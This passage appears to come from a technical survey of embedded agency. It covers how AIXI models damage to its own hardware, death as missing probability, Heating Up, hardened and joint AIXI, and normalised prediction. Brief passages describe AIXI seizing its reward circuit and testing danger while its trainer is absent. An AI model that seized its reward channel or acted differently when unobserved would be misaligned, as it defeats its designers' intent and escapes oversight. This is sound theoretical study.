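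## Damage, side channels and the agent's own hardware

The separated model assumes no side channels between agent and world, but a computer running an agent has many. Somebody can unplug or rewire it, and even when it sends no action, it draws power, gives off heat and takes time to compute.

In 2014, contributors to the forum LessWrong argued at length about whether AIXI would act foolishly if it ran on a physical machine. Much of the dispute depended on which kinds of damage AIXI's hypotheses can describe.

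### The anvil

Bensinger gave the example of an anvil landing on an agent's head, which any physical agent should be able to foresee. In his example, the owners of a computer powerful enough to run AIXI reward the agent for scientific discoveries. It does so well that they let it design its own experiments, and it then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Yudkowsky called this the anvil problem.

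A program among AIXI's hypotheses can simulate the anvil and the crushed computer in detail, and it can return a black picture and a reward of zero at every later step. But the program takes all actions as given, including those after the impact, so it can't represent the end of the computation that chooses them.

Bensinger argued that AIXI wouldn't even expect the black picture. AIXI has never experienced its own destruction, so programs whose percepts go blank after the impact fit its past no better than programs whose percepts continue, and they need extra bits to specify the change. He compared AIXI to a person whose toaster has burned and cut them all morning. That person would expect more injuries from the toaster, but wouldn't expect it to end the universe.

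This argument seems too strong. It works for programs that only extend patterns in the percepts, but a short program for a robot's percepts would probably simulate physics and read the signal in the simulated camera's cable. Once the simulated anvil has crushed the camera, the cable carries no signal, so the program returns black without any extra instruction and would need extra bits to continue returning pictures.

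The difficulty is with AIXI's output. Suppose the anvil misses the camera and the robot's arm but crushes the computer between them. The program has to insert AIXI's action into the simulated machine at some point, for example at the processor's output pin. Damage beyond that pin, such as a cut cable to the arm, has its normal effects, but damage to the processor has no effect because the program inserts the action regardless of the processor's state. The program therefore predicts that the arm will keep carrying out AIXI's actions after the anvil has crushed the computer.

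One commenter who had been defending AIXI traced a simulated signal through the machine, found this gap, and withdrew the objection, at least for a while. A program could fill the gap with a clause that makes actions have no effect once the processor is broken. AIXI's hypotheses include such programs, but the clause makes them longer, and AIXI may have seen no evidence for it.

### Damage as lost reward

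V_V, a commenter on Bensinger's post, replied that the usual model of an agent can already describe its destruction. For an agent that maximises reward, destruction means that the world enters a state in which the agent can never again earn much reward. V_V thought the post had conflated two problems. The first is how to learn in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. Theorists call such environments non-ergodic, and they often avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can always recover. V_V doubted that this problem has a general solution, since a learner needs either built-in knowledge of the dangers or a supervisor. The second problem is how to plan when actions can modify the agent, which V_V thought was easier, at least for computable relatives of AIXI.

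Bensinger accepted that an agent could evaluate its destruction this way, but said that knowing when it will die is only part of what it needs to know about the physical conditions its computation depends on.

He also published comments from anonymous specialists on AIXI. One saw no real difference between observations ending and an endless series of black observations with the lowest possible reward, and thought it somewhat arbitrary to call either one death. The specialist added that AIXI may not know anvils are dangerous until it has tried one, but that the same is true of every learner, including people. Parents in the discussion agreed that small children survive largely because somebody watches them.

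Some commenters suggested teaching AIXI with something like pain, a drop in reward whenever its body is at risk. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves severely even though they know they have bodies, which gives the suggestion some support. Bensinger expected it to fail. AIXI might notice that the punishments come from the trainer pressing a button, and test what happens near a cliff when the trainer is away. It might also suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom.

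AIXI's willingness to run such a test depends on how much reward it would give up. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and 100 steps remain. If AIXI expects 0.5 per step from ordinary work, it gives up 50 by jumping. Even if jumping could earn it the full reward of 1 at every later step, it would jump only if it gave that outcome a probability above one half. If ordinary work pays 0.02 per step, it gives up only 2, and a probability just over 2% is enough. An agent that expects little reward is therefore more likely to try a dangerous test.

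AIXI might also learn about large losses from small ones. One commenter imagined it running on several machines in different places that share their data. It could find by experiment that destroying one machine leaves it unable to see or act at that location. It would then have good evidence about what happens when it loses them all.

The specialist extended this reply from destruction to malfunction. Suppose somebody rewires the robot at step 718 so that the command for the left arm moves the right one. AIXI sends the command, sees the wrong arm move, and learns the new connection. Its hypotheses include an environment in which the rewiring happens at step 718, as long as a program can compute the change. The specialist said the same about changes to the sensors.

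This reply covers any damage between AIXI's choice and its effect, or between the world and AIXI's percepts, but it assumes that AIXI itself always makes the right choice. One critic remarked that a computable approximation of AIXI wouldn't pay a penny to keep a cosmic ray away from the memory that stores its code, because it assumes it will keep choosing as its formula prescribes.

The same assumption affects hardware upgrades. Bensinger thought AIXI would see no reason to improve its own processor, because its choices don't depend on a processor in any of its hypotheses. The specialist answered that a chip able to run AIXI would need no upgrade, and that AIXI could still learn to improve the rest of the robot. This answer holds for AIXI itself, but a computable approximation could often benefit from a faster processor.

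Bensinger also objected that AIXI would seize control of the circuit that delivers its rewards. He acknowledged that this is a different kind of problem, since seizing the circuit does maximise AIXI's reward. It is a failure only by the standards of the people who wanted AIXI to do something else.

### Death as missing probability

Bensinger had written that a standard Solomonoff inductor has no hypotheses in which its data come to an end. This isn't so. Some programs run forever without returning another percept, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so AIXI's mixture includes environments whose probabilities add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

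$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

If an action leads to one percept with probability 0.6, to another with probability 0.3, and to no others, then with probability 0.1 no percept arrives and the agent dies, which is what death means here. A policy gives actions only for histories that end in a percept, so the interaction between agent and environment stops.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises reward treats this kind of death exactly like a state that it can never leave and in which every reward is zero, because missing probability and zero reward both add nothing to the expected total. This agrees with the specialist's view that an ending and an endless blank are equivalent, provided that the reward throughout the blank is zero.

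Since death always counts as zero, whether the agent avoids or seeks it depends on the sign of the other rewards. Suppose ten steps remain, and the agent can either work for 0.4 per step or take an action that kills it at once. Working is worth 4 and dying is worth 0, so it works. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, working is worth −6 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself. Normally, subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the agent's choice, because every policy would lose the same 10, but here dying at once loses nothing.

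The general results concern AIμ, the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it, provided some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety measure, so that an AI would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, though they admit that a suicidal machine would pose dangers of its own.

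AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying, and survival biases the estimate. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two environments that are alike except that one kills it with probability 0.1 at every step and the other never does. After it has survived $n$ steps, the odds for the deadly environment are $0.9^n$ to 1, or about 1 to 8 after 20 steps and 1 to 100 after 44. If the deadly environment is the real one, the agent still faces a 10% risk at the next step. Only its own death could have corrected the estimate, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI is in a risky computable environment and keeps surviving, its estimate of the risk on the path it is taking falls to zero.

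AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on other paths need not decrease. If AIXI has never jumped off a cliff, surviving on level ground gives it no evidence about jumping, so it may go on believing that the fall would kill it. That belief protects AIXI only if AIXI held it from the start. The formalism lets AIXI represent death, but it doesn't ensure that AIXI expects an anvil to kill it.

Whether missing probability means death is also debatable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that one can just as naturally read it as total ignorance about what comes next. They calculate expected utility with Choquet integrals, a tool from the theory of imprecise probabilities, and recover the standard value function as a special case.

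In its cautious form, a Choquet integral values the missing probability at the worst possible continuation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst continuation has zero reward, so it is as bad as death. If they lie between −1 and 0, it has a reward of −1 at every step, and the agent no longer has a reason to seek it. The agent is therefore suicidal because we interpret missing probability as death and assign death a value of zero, though the mathematics requires neither choice.

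### The heat of computation

An agent can also cause trouble just by thinking. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game called Heating Up, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize for a reward of 1, while action X cracks the box open and takes all ten for a reward of 10. X requires the agent to reverse a hash (find the input that a scrambling function turned into a given output), which takes an enormous amount of computation. A thermometer in the box measures the heat coming from the agent. If the agent gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes, and the reward is 0 whatever the agent does.

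Soares argues that Hutter's framework can't model this game, because the reward depends on how the agent arrives at its action. The difficulty is clearest with a second agent that already has the answer to the hash in memory.

| How the agent proceeds | Action | Heat | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize | P | low | 1 |
| Searches for the answer | X | high | 0 |
| Looks up a stored answer | X | low | 10 |

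The last two agents send the same action, so an environment $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ has to give them the same chance of each reward, and no environment of this kind fits all three rows.

In the forum discussion of *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), the commenter benjyhirsch suggested that heat sensors could feed into the agent's percepts, so that it could learn from experience which of its actions are followed by heat. Soares, posting as So8res, replied that the agent might well succeed if the game included a channel for heat. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has no such channel, so a high score on it is no reason to expect success.

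Soares thought AIXItl would almost certainly fail. AIXItl is a computable variant of AIXI that considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$. It searches about $2^l$ programs at every step and can't choose to compute less for a while. It could sense its own temperature but couldn't use that information to cool down. Soares was less concerned with the game itself than with the lack of any definition of good performance for agents whose hardware is part of the problem.

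In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) considers Heating Up a weak example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn how they affect the environment, including how much heat they give off. If it doesn't control them, the game is unfair, although the agent could still learn to predict that it will heat up. Whether the game is fair therefore depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent.

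Wyeth's first case amounts to adding "search for the answer" to the list of actions. The two agents that send X then have different histories, so an ordinary environment can treat them differently. The game therefore doesn't show a permanent limit of the separated model, though it does show that a theorist can't draw up the list of actions by looking only at the motors. Adding computations to the list also leaves open how the agent chooses which to run, since choosing takes computation too. AIXI gives no guidance here because it has unlimited computing power.

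### The radiation robot

In Wyeth's preferred version of the game, overheating damages the agent's hardware and makes it take actions it didn't intend. He also gives a simpler example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot cleaning up after a nuclear disaster. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because "it does not predict its own decisions, it plans them".

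For example, suppose the robot gets a reward of 6 for each visit to a shielded room. In a radioactive room, it gets 10 if it cleans and 0 if it smashes the equipment. The robot always intends to clean, but radiation makes it smash the equipment on half of its visits there. The average reward in the radioactive room is 5, so the robot should choose the shielded one.

Whether AIXI learns this depends on what the history records as its action. If the history records the action that the damaged hardware carried out, then after 100 visits it contains about 50 cases of cleaning followed by a reward of 10 and 50 cases of smashing followed by 0. AIXI concludes, correctly, that cleaning gives 10 and smashing gives 0. Its programs take actions as given, so they don't have to explain why it smashed anything. When it plans its next visit, it assumes that it will clean, so it expects 10 and goes back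 in. It keeps doing this however many visits it makes, and averages 1 less per visit than it would in the shielded room.

If the history instead records the action that AIXI chose, it contains 100 cases of cleaning, half of them followed by a reward of 0. AIXI learns that cleaning in this room yields an average reward of 5, and it stays out. As with the specialist's rewired arm, the fault lies between the choice and its effect.

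The two sides in 2014 mostly left open whether the history records the action AIXI chose or the one its hardware sent. One commenter suggested that AIXI could find out which computer it runs on by looking for a machine whose outputs always match its own, making a small, harmless change to that machine, and watching the results. This works if the history records what AIXI chose, because AIXI would see its arm do something else. If the history records what the altered machine sent, the recorded action agrees with its result, and AIXI does not notice the change.

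### Hardened AIXI

AIXI's definition determines its actions only for histories that AIXI itself could have produced. If the hardware takes an action that AIXI would never choose, a theorist has to add a rule for what happens next. The most obvious rule is for AIXI to accept the recorded actions and act as well as it can from there. AIXI then learns about its environment from the results of those actions, but not about the hardware that took them.

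Wyeth and Hutter devised a different rule, and Wyeth calls the resulting agent "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation. At every step, it recomputes what it would have chosen at each earlier step:

$$a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}).$$

The agent works out $a^*_1$ from the empty history, then $a^*_2$ from $a^*_1$ and the first percept, and so on. A fixed rule for breaking ties makes the sequence unique. The agent then plans as though it had taken these actions, ignoring the recorded ones. It can still find out what its body did if its percepts show this, such as when the camera shows the arm.

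The cleaning robot would recompute its choice for every visit, get "clean" each time, and compare that with pictures of smashed equipment. It would learn that choosing to clean works only half the time in the radioactive room and would move to the shielded room.

To state the result in general, let $\mu$ be the environment that responds to the actions the hardware carries out. An action-corruption function $f$ gives the probability that the hardware carries out $a'_t$ when the agent has chosen $a_t$. Together they form a new environment, which responds to the agent's choices:

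$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,e_{<i}).$$

Under $\mu$, the robot receives a reward of 10 for cleaning the radioactive room, while under $\mu_f$ it receives 10 or 0 with equal probability when it chooses to clean the room.

Hardened AIXI, running on hardware with corruption $f$ in environment $\mu$, receives any given series of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI on perfect hardware in $\mu_f$. This is because the percepts determine the recomputed choices $a^*$, so the joint probability of the percepts and the executed actions is $\mu(e\,\|\,a')$ times the factors of $f$ for those choices. Summing over the executed actions gives $\mu_f(e\,\|\,a^*)$. If programs can compute both $\mu$ and $f$, then $\mu_f$ is among AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI can learn about the corruption as it learns about anything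 else.

This also suggests a way to deal with the anvil. Before engineers give the agent a strong body, they interfere with its processor in small, reversible ways. The agent sees that physical changes to this machine make its actions differ from the ones it chose, in ways determined by the laws of physics. A program that fits these observations will probably predict that crushing the machine would permanently corrupt the agent's actions and perhaps end its reward. The agent therefore leaves the anvil alone, although none of its hypotheses represent the machine as producing its choices.

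The theorem is exact, but the argument about the anvil is informal and depends on careful engineers. The theorem also assumes that the agent recomputes its choices without error, but a robot would have to do this on the hardware that the radiation is damaging. Hardened AIXI also takes its stored percepts as given, so flipped bits in that part of memory could mislead it.

An approximation that gets more computing power may recompute its past choices, find better ones, and classify its earlier mistakes as corruption. It might conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, which would give it a reason to upgrade itself. No one has proved that it would, because its choices may not converge in a regular way as its computing power grows. Hardened AIXI learns about its hardware only when something interferes with that hardware. Seeing that computers exist may not be enough for it to consider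 that it runs on one. Wyeth has since proposed another agent, self-reflective AIXI, which handles many kinds of corruption without recomputing anything.

### Putting the hardware into the state

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) puts the agent's hardware inside the world from the start, by making its sensors, policy and actuators part of the environment's state. The agent is *sensitive* to a feature of the state if that feature changes how any of these parts works. In the notation used for the ring of cells, the reading map, the writing map and the policy would all depend on the world state $w$. The cleaning robot's policy is sensitive to radiation, and an animal's sensors, policy and actuators are all sensitive to many things.

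Sensitivity comes in degrees. Christov-Moore and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning agents already have some, because the rewards they receive change their policies. But the simulated world usually can't affect their sensors, their basic actions or the algorithm that selects their policies. A designer could add sensitivity gradually, for example by making an agent's eyesight fade unless it collects some resource.

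In a *terminal state*, the sensors, policy and actuators no longer work, and nothing resets the agent. An agent that faces such states is *mortal*. Its *integrity* is the extent to which it avoids them, and it has lost its integrity once every policy it could follow leads to one. Its *health* is the probability that it keeps its integrity over a given period. Its *vulnerability* is the extent to which its sensitivity can harm its integrity. If a robot with a failing battery has driven into a pit and can neither climb out nor recharge, it has already lost its integrity, even if it can still see and move. Martin and colleagues' probability of death at the next step would not yet reflect this loss.

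Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that mortal agents of this kind would learn more general models of the world and might come to care for others. They offer this as a research framework, and it goes well beyond what their definitions establish. The definitions directly describe damage to the policy, which AIXI's hypotheses can't. But they cover only the world's effects on the agent, and Heating Up also requires the agent's computation to affect the world.

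The framework still treats actions as inputs, because the probabilities of the next state depend on the present state and an action. An agent that compares its options using such a model must therefore override the output of its simulated hardware, as the writing map overrode the law in the ring of cells. It must also decide which hardware faults the override cancels.

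## Predicting one's own actions together with one's percepts

AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only its percepts, so it has trouble with copies of itself and with damage to its own processor. The most direct remedy is to have it predict its actions as well. Wyeth recalls that when he first worked with Hutter, he thought he had solved the problem by applying Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. He now thinks the method is possible but makes a worse theory of intelligence.

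Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. Other researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

### How actions become evidence

Joint AIXI's hypotheses are rules $\rho_i$ that assign probabilities to entire histories, including the actions. One of them might describe a universe whose physics moves both the agent's arm and the objects around it. If $\rho_i$ has prior weight $w_i$, the universal distribution gives a history $h$ the probability $M(h)=\sum_i w_i\,\rho_i(h)$. After the history $h_{<t}$ and a new action $a_t$, the probability of the next percept is

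$$M(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{M(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{M(h_{<t}a_t)}=\sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\,\rho_i(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),$$

where

$$w_i(h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\rho_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\sum_j w_j\,\rho_j(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

Each hypothesis makes its own prediction, and its current weight determines how much that prediction counts. The weight is proportional to

$$w_i\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_i(a_k\mid h_{<k})\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho_i(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

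The first product measures how well the hypothesis predicted the actions, and the second measures how well it predicted the percepts. AIXI's weights contain only the second because, as Suwandi (2026) explains in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, an ordinary mixture of environments combines every environment with the same policy. The probability of an action is therefore the same under all of them and cancels.

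Suppose an agent has two levers and two equally likely hypotheses. In this example, both levers always pay the same.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent pulls left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Payout from either lever | 10 | 0 |

If the agent pulls left, joint AIXI raises the weight of Hypothesis 1 to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9$$

and lowers the weight of Hypothesis 2 to 0.1. AIXI leaves both at 0.5. AIXI therefore expects 5 from either lever, while joint AIXI expects 9 from the left lever and 1 from the right. It would give up almost 8 to pull left, although pulling left does not increase the payout. Wyeth and Hutter describe the rule as a kind of evidential decision theory.

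The link between action and payout disappears if the prior treats agent and environment as independent. Suppose four hypotheses, each with weight 0.25, pair each of the two tendencies to pull left with each of the two payouts. After a left pull, the two hypotheses that made it likely have weight 0.45 each, and the other two have 0.05 each. One hypothesis in each pair has a payout of 10, so the probability of that payout is still 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that a joint mixture with independent weights for policies and environments makes the same predictions about percepts as AIXI's mixture, up to a constant factor.

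The universal distribution also contains hypotheses in which actions and percepts have a common source, and these can be useful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that a preference for short programs favours worlds with similar agents. Two unrelated 1,000-bit policies take about 2,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one such policy take little more than 1,000. An agent in a world with copies of itself should learn about them from its own choices, which AIXI cannot do.

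### Why the agent's own actions are too hard to predict

AIXI's hypotheses give probabilities that a program can approximate from below. Its estimates rise towards the true value and never exceed it, but the program may never be able to compute how close they are. AIXI chooses an action by comparing expected rewards calculated from these probabilities. If two actions are nearly tied, a better approximation can reverse their order.

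AIXI's actions are therefore harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can generate. Wyeth and Hutter note that its exact actions may be as hard to compute as problems at level $\Delta^0_3$. Some problems at this level can't be solved by an ordinary program that keeps revising its guesses, even with unlimited time. If AIXI may choose any action whose value is close enough to the best, such a program can eventually settle on one, but the problem still can't be solved by approximation from below.

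This doesn't affect ordinary AIXI's learning guarantee, which requires only that the environment be among its hypotheses. But the sequence that joint AIXI has to learn includes its own actions, and Wyeth writes that "AIXI is too smart for AIXI to be able to understand it". If no hypothesis generates the whole sequence, the problem is not realizable, however simple the environment is.

Poor predictions of its own actions might not matter, however, because joint AIXI chooses its actions by planning. It only needs to predict the percepts that would follow each action, and these may be a simple function of the actions. The question is whether Solomonoff's predictor can learn a simple rule for half of a sequence when the other half follows no rule it can represent. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the action half, so they study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses it.

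### An environment that copies the action

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, answered this question for sequences of bits. Hutter had posed it years earlier, and it had resisted experts' attempts for six years. They consider sequences such as

$$00\;11\;11\;00\;11\dots$$

in which each even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. Any child would soon predict the even bits. The question also matters for classification, where a learner sees pictures of letters and has to name each letter. The rule for naming letters may be simple even if no simple rule generates the pictures.

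Wyeth and Hutter take the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts. This gives the copy environment, which returns every action unchanged:

$$\mu^{\text{id}}(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }e_t=a_t,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They then apply a theorem of Lattimore and colleagues, which implies that for some infinite sequence of actions,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}M(e_t=a_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)<1.$$

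So the predicted probability of the copied bit repeatedly falls below some fixed number less than 1, however much experience the predictor has.

The proof relies on programs that stop producing output. Because of them, $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is smaller than $M(x)$, and the difference is the probability that the sequence ends after $x$. Lattimore and colleagues first construct a string after which the predictor assigns a high probability to the sequence ending. They choose a number $n$, start with the empty string $z$, and approximate $M$ from below. Whenever the approximation shows that $z$ followed by one bit has probability above $2^{-n}$, they append the other bit to $z$. Each addition excludes more than $2^{-n}$ of the total probability, so $z$ must stop growing. Each of its two continuations then has probability at most $2^{-n}$.

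But $z$ itself is fairly probable, because a program that contains $n$ can carry out this procedure and print $z$ as it goes. Apart from a constant, the program needs only $K(n)$ bits, so the probability that $z$ continues is at most about

$$\frac{2\times2^{-n}}{2^{-K(n)}}=2^{\,1-n+K(n)}.$$

Describing $n=100$ takes about 13 bits, ignoring constants, so this is about $2^{-86}$. The program that printed $z$ keeps searching for another bit to add and never finds one.

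The second step joins such strings into an infinite sequence, making each one extreme enough to outweigh the effect of the strings before it. The third step doubles every bit. If a program prints a string and then stops printing, a fixed number of extra bits turns it into one that prints the doubled string but stops just before the last copied bit. The predictor therefore assigns at least a fixed fraction of its probability to the sequence ending there, at infinitely many of the copied bits.

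Lattimore and colleagues point out that the right bit always keeps a probability above some positive constant, so $M$ can still be used to guess it. The predictor doesn't come to expect the wrong bit. Martin and colleagues interpret missing probability as death. Under that interpretation, joint AIXI would repeatedly expect a substantial chance of dying before the next percept, although the environment has always copied its action.

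### Comparing the two mixtures

The probability that the joint predictor gives to a whole series of percepts is

$$M(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}M(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

For the adversary's actions in the copy environment, infinitely many of these factors are below a fixed number less than 1, so the product tends to zero. If that number were 0.8, for example, 21 such factors would bring the product below 1%.

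AIXI's mixture $\xi$ includes the copy environment as one of its terms. Up to a constant factor, it therefore satisfies

$$\xi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\ge2^{-K(\mu^{\text{id}})}$$

for every action sequence and every $t$. If the copy environment takes 20 bits to describe, AIXI's total surprise is at most about 20 bits, but the joint predictor's total surprise grows without limit.

One mixture *dominates* another if it always assigns at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other assigns. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the joint predictor doesn't dominate $\xi$, because the joint predictor's probability tends to zero while $\xi$'s stays above a positive constant. They conjecture that $\xi$ doesn't dominate the joint predictor either, since learning from actions should sometimes help with predicting percepts.

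They also describe a third mixture, which dominates both. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by keeping only its predictions of percepts, and updates the weights of these environments on percepts alone. In the lever example it would leave both weights at 0.5, as AIXI does. But the mixture also includes the joint predictor as one of its environments, so it can still benefit from evidence in the actions if the joint predictor predicts the percepts better.

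The copy theorem may depend on how one constructs the universal distribution. Lattimore and colleagues state that their results hold for every universal machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, define $M$ more broadly, as any rule approximable from below that dominates all others of that kind. They think the failure occurs for some of these rules but not all. If they are right, two universal distributions that agree up to a constant factor can differ in whether they learn to copy a bit.

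### What normalisation repairs

Since the missing probability causes the failure, an obvious repair is to remove it. Solomonoff normalisation divides the probability of each next symbol by the total for all possible next symbols:

$$\hat M(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

If $M$ gives the right bit 0.55, the wrong bit 0.05 and an ending 0.4, the normalised probability of the right bit is $0.55/0.6\approx0.92$.

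Lattimore and colleagues prove that this is enough to learn any pattern that a program can compute. Let $f$ be a program that takes the sequence so far as input and outputs either a prediction of the next bit or no prediction. If $f$ makes infinitely many predictions and all of them are correct, then the probability that $\hat M$ assigns to the bits that $f$ predicts tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

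To prove this, they consider all programs that eventually contradict $f$ and cut off the output of each one at its first wrong bit. Each program now has a definite last bit, and $f$ shows where it is. Such programs are much rarer than programs that may continue. If $m(x)$ is the probability that a random program prints exactly $x$ and halts, then up to a constant factor the wrong bit has at most the normalised probability

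$$\frac{m(x)}{M(x)},$$

where $x$ is the sequence up to and including the right bit. This ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence. The programs that caused the earlier failure don't count towards $m$, because they go silent without halting.

Wyeth and Hutter use this theorem to show that normalised joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment among AIXI's hypotheses, provided the percepts never end. In such an environment, a program can compute the next percept from the history and the latest action, so it can serve as $f$. If there are more than two possible percepts, a binary code reduces the problem to bits.

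Normalised probabilities add up to one, so the repaired agent can't represent its own death as missing probability, only as a state with its own percepts, such as an endless series of black pictures. Normalisation doesn't make prediction harder to compute, however. Lattimore and colleagues note that a program can approximate the conditional probabilities with or without normalisation, though in both cases its estimates may fall as well as rise.

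### How quickly the normalised predictor learns

The 2011 proof gave no rate of learning, and it relied on a result about $m(x)/M(x)$ that its discoverers had communicated privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of that result, so they wrote a new proof, which also bounds the errors.

They turn the problem into a game between Alice and Bob, who each distribute a limited amount of probability over strings. Alice tries to put a large amount on continuations that break the pattern, relative to what Bob has put on the same path. A computable winning strategy for Bob defines a hypothesis about as long as the pattern's program. The universal distribution gives that hypothesis some weight, which limits the distribution's errors.

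Let the error at a step be the probability that the predictor gives to the wrong bit. For a pattern with a $k$-bit program, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the squared errors add up to at most a constant times $k^4\,4^k$. For AIXI's kind of mixture, if each percept depends only on the latest action, the unsquared errors add up to at most $k\ln2$ plus a constant. With $k=20$, and ignoring the constants, the first bound is about $2\times10^{17}$ and the second about 14. Both are upper bounds, and nobody knows whether the sum of squared errors can actually grow exponentially with $k$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also have a polynomial bound for the case in which each percept depends only on the latest action and the program runs within a fixed time limit.

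Some gap between the two mixtures is certainly real, even in an environment that returns 0 whatever the agent does. For arbitrarily large $N$, there are sequences of $N$ actions for which the joint predictor's total error is at least a constant times

$$\frac{\log N}{(\log\log N)^2}.$$

AIXI's mixture keeps its total error bounded in the same environment, so the joint predictor is provably worse there. But the lower bound on the joint predictor's error grows extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it reaches only about 10 after $2^{1000}$ steps, before multiplying by the unknown constant. The proof therefore gives little reason to think that an agent would notice the difference.

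### Would joint AIXI defeat its own predictor?

In the negative theorems, an adversary can choose the actions, but a deployed joint AIXI would choose its own. No one has shown that it would produce one of the failing sequences. In the copy environment the percept is also the reward, so the best policy is to send 1 every time. If joint AIXI ever settled on that policy, its whole history would be computable, and Solomonoff's original guarantee would apply even without normalisation. Because that guarantee covers every computable sequence, the failing sequences can't be computable.

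That doesn't show joint AIXI is safe in general. It might not settle on the best policy, and in a complicated environment its choices could remain uncomputable forever. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

Lattimore and colleagues listed environments with chance in them as a problem in 2011, and the case is still open. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 whenever the agent presses a switch. Nobody knows whether normalised joint AIXI must learn this probability if the presses follow no computable rule. The proof for deterministic patterns cuts off each program's output at its first wrong bit, but no single outcome of the lamp is wrong. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to this case, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov's theorems cover only deterministic patterns.

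Suwandi applies the non-domination result to sequence models trained on whole transcripts of interactions. Such a model predicts actions and responses together, and this alone doesn't guarantee that it predicts the responses as well as a mixture that takes the actions as given.

### Planning with predicted actions

Although joint AIXI predicts its actions, its plans ignore those predictions. It searches through future actions as AIXI does and assumes that it will take the best one at every step. Wyeth thinks it more natural for an agent that is uncertain about its future actions to plan only one step ahead:

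$$a_t=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots\mid h_{<t}\,a\,\right].$$

The expectation covers the agent's later actions as well as its percepts, so it includes the agent's predictions of its own mistakes.

Predicting its own actions can help the cleaning robot that misbehaves when exposed to radiation. Joint AIXI still makes the same mistake as AIXI, because it plans to clean the radioactive room and expects a reward of 10. A one-step planner that has learned how often it smashes the equipment expects only 5, so it chooses the shielded room, where the reward is 6.

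But an agent that doubts its future actions may miss opportunities. Wyeth gives an example, suggested by the forum user Diffractor, of an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island. Once in the water, the agent could swim or let itself drown. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, drowning is worth −100, and staying put is worth 0. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to swimming once it is in the water, it expects a value of $0.9\times10-0.1\times100=-1$ from jumping in. It therefore stays put and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI plans to jump in and swim, and expects a value of 10.

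An earlier agent called Self-AIXI also plans one step ahead, but it keeps a mixture over policies that it updates on actions and a separate mixture over environments that it updates on percepts. It therefore avoids the joint predictor's failure in the copy environment. The published proof that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI depends on an assumption about actions the agent doesn't take. Wyeth objects that this assumption nearly amounts to the conclusion, since it requires the swimmer to know already that it would swim. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) offers a proof technique meant to remove the assumption.

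The proof also requires that the set of policies Self-AIXI considers include its actual policy, but gives no example of such a set. Wyeth argues that reflective oracles can supply one.

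## Hypotheses that can contain the agent itself

AIXI's hypotheses leave out any world that contains a second AIXI, and Self-AIXI needs a set of policies that includes its own policy. Both agents need hypotheses about something as powerful as themselves.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists studied this difficulty first. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about players who play the same game repeatedly and learn about each other by Bayes' rule. If each player's prior gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others are using, then play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

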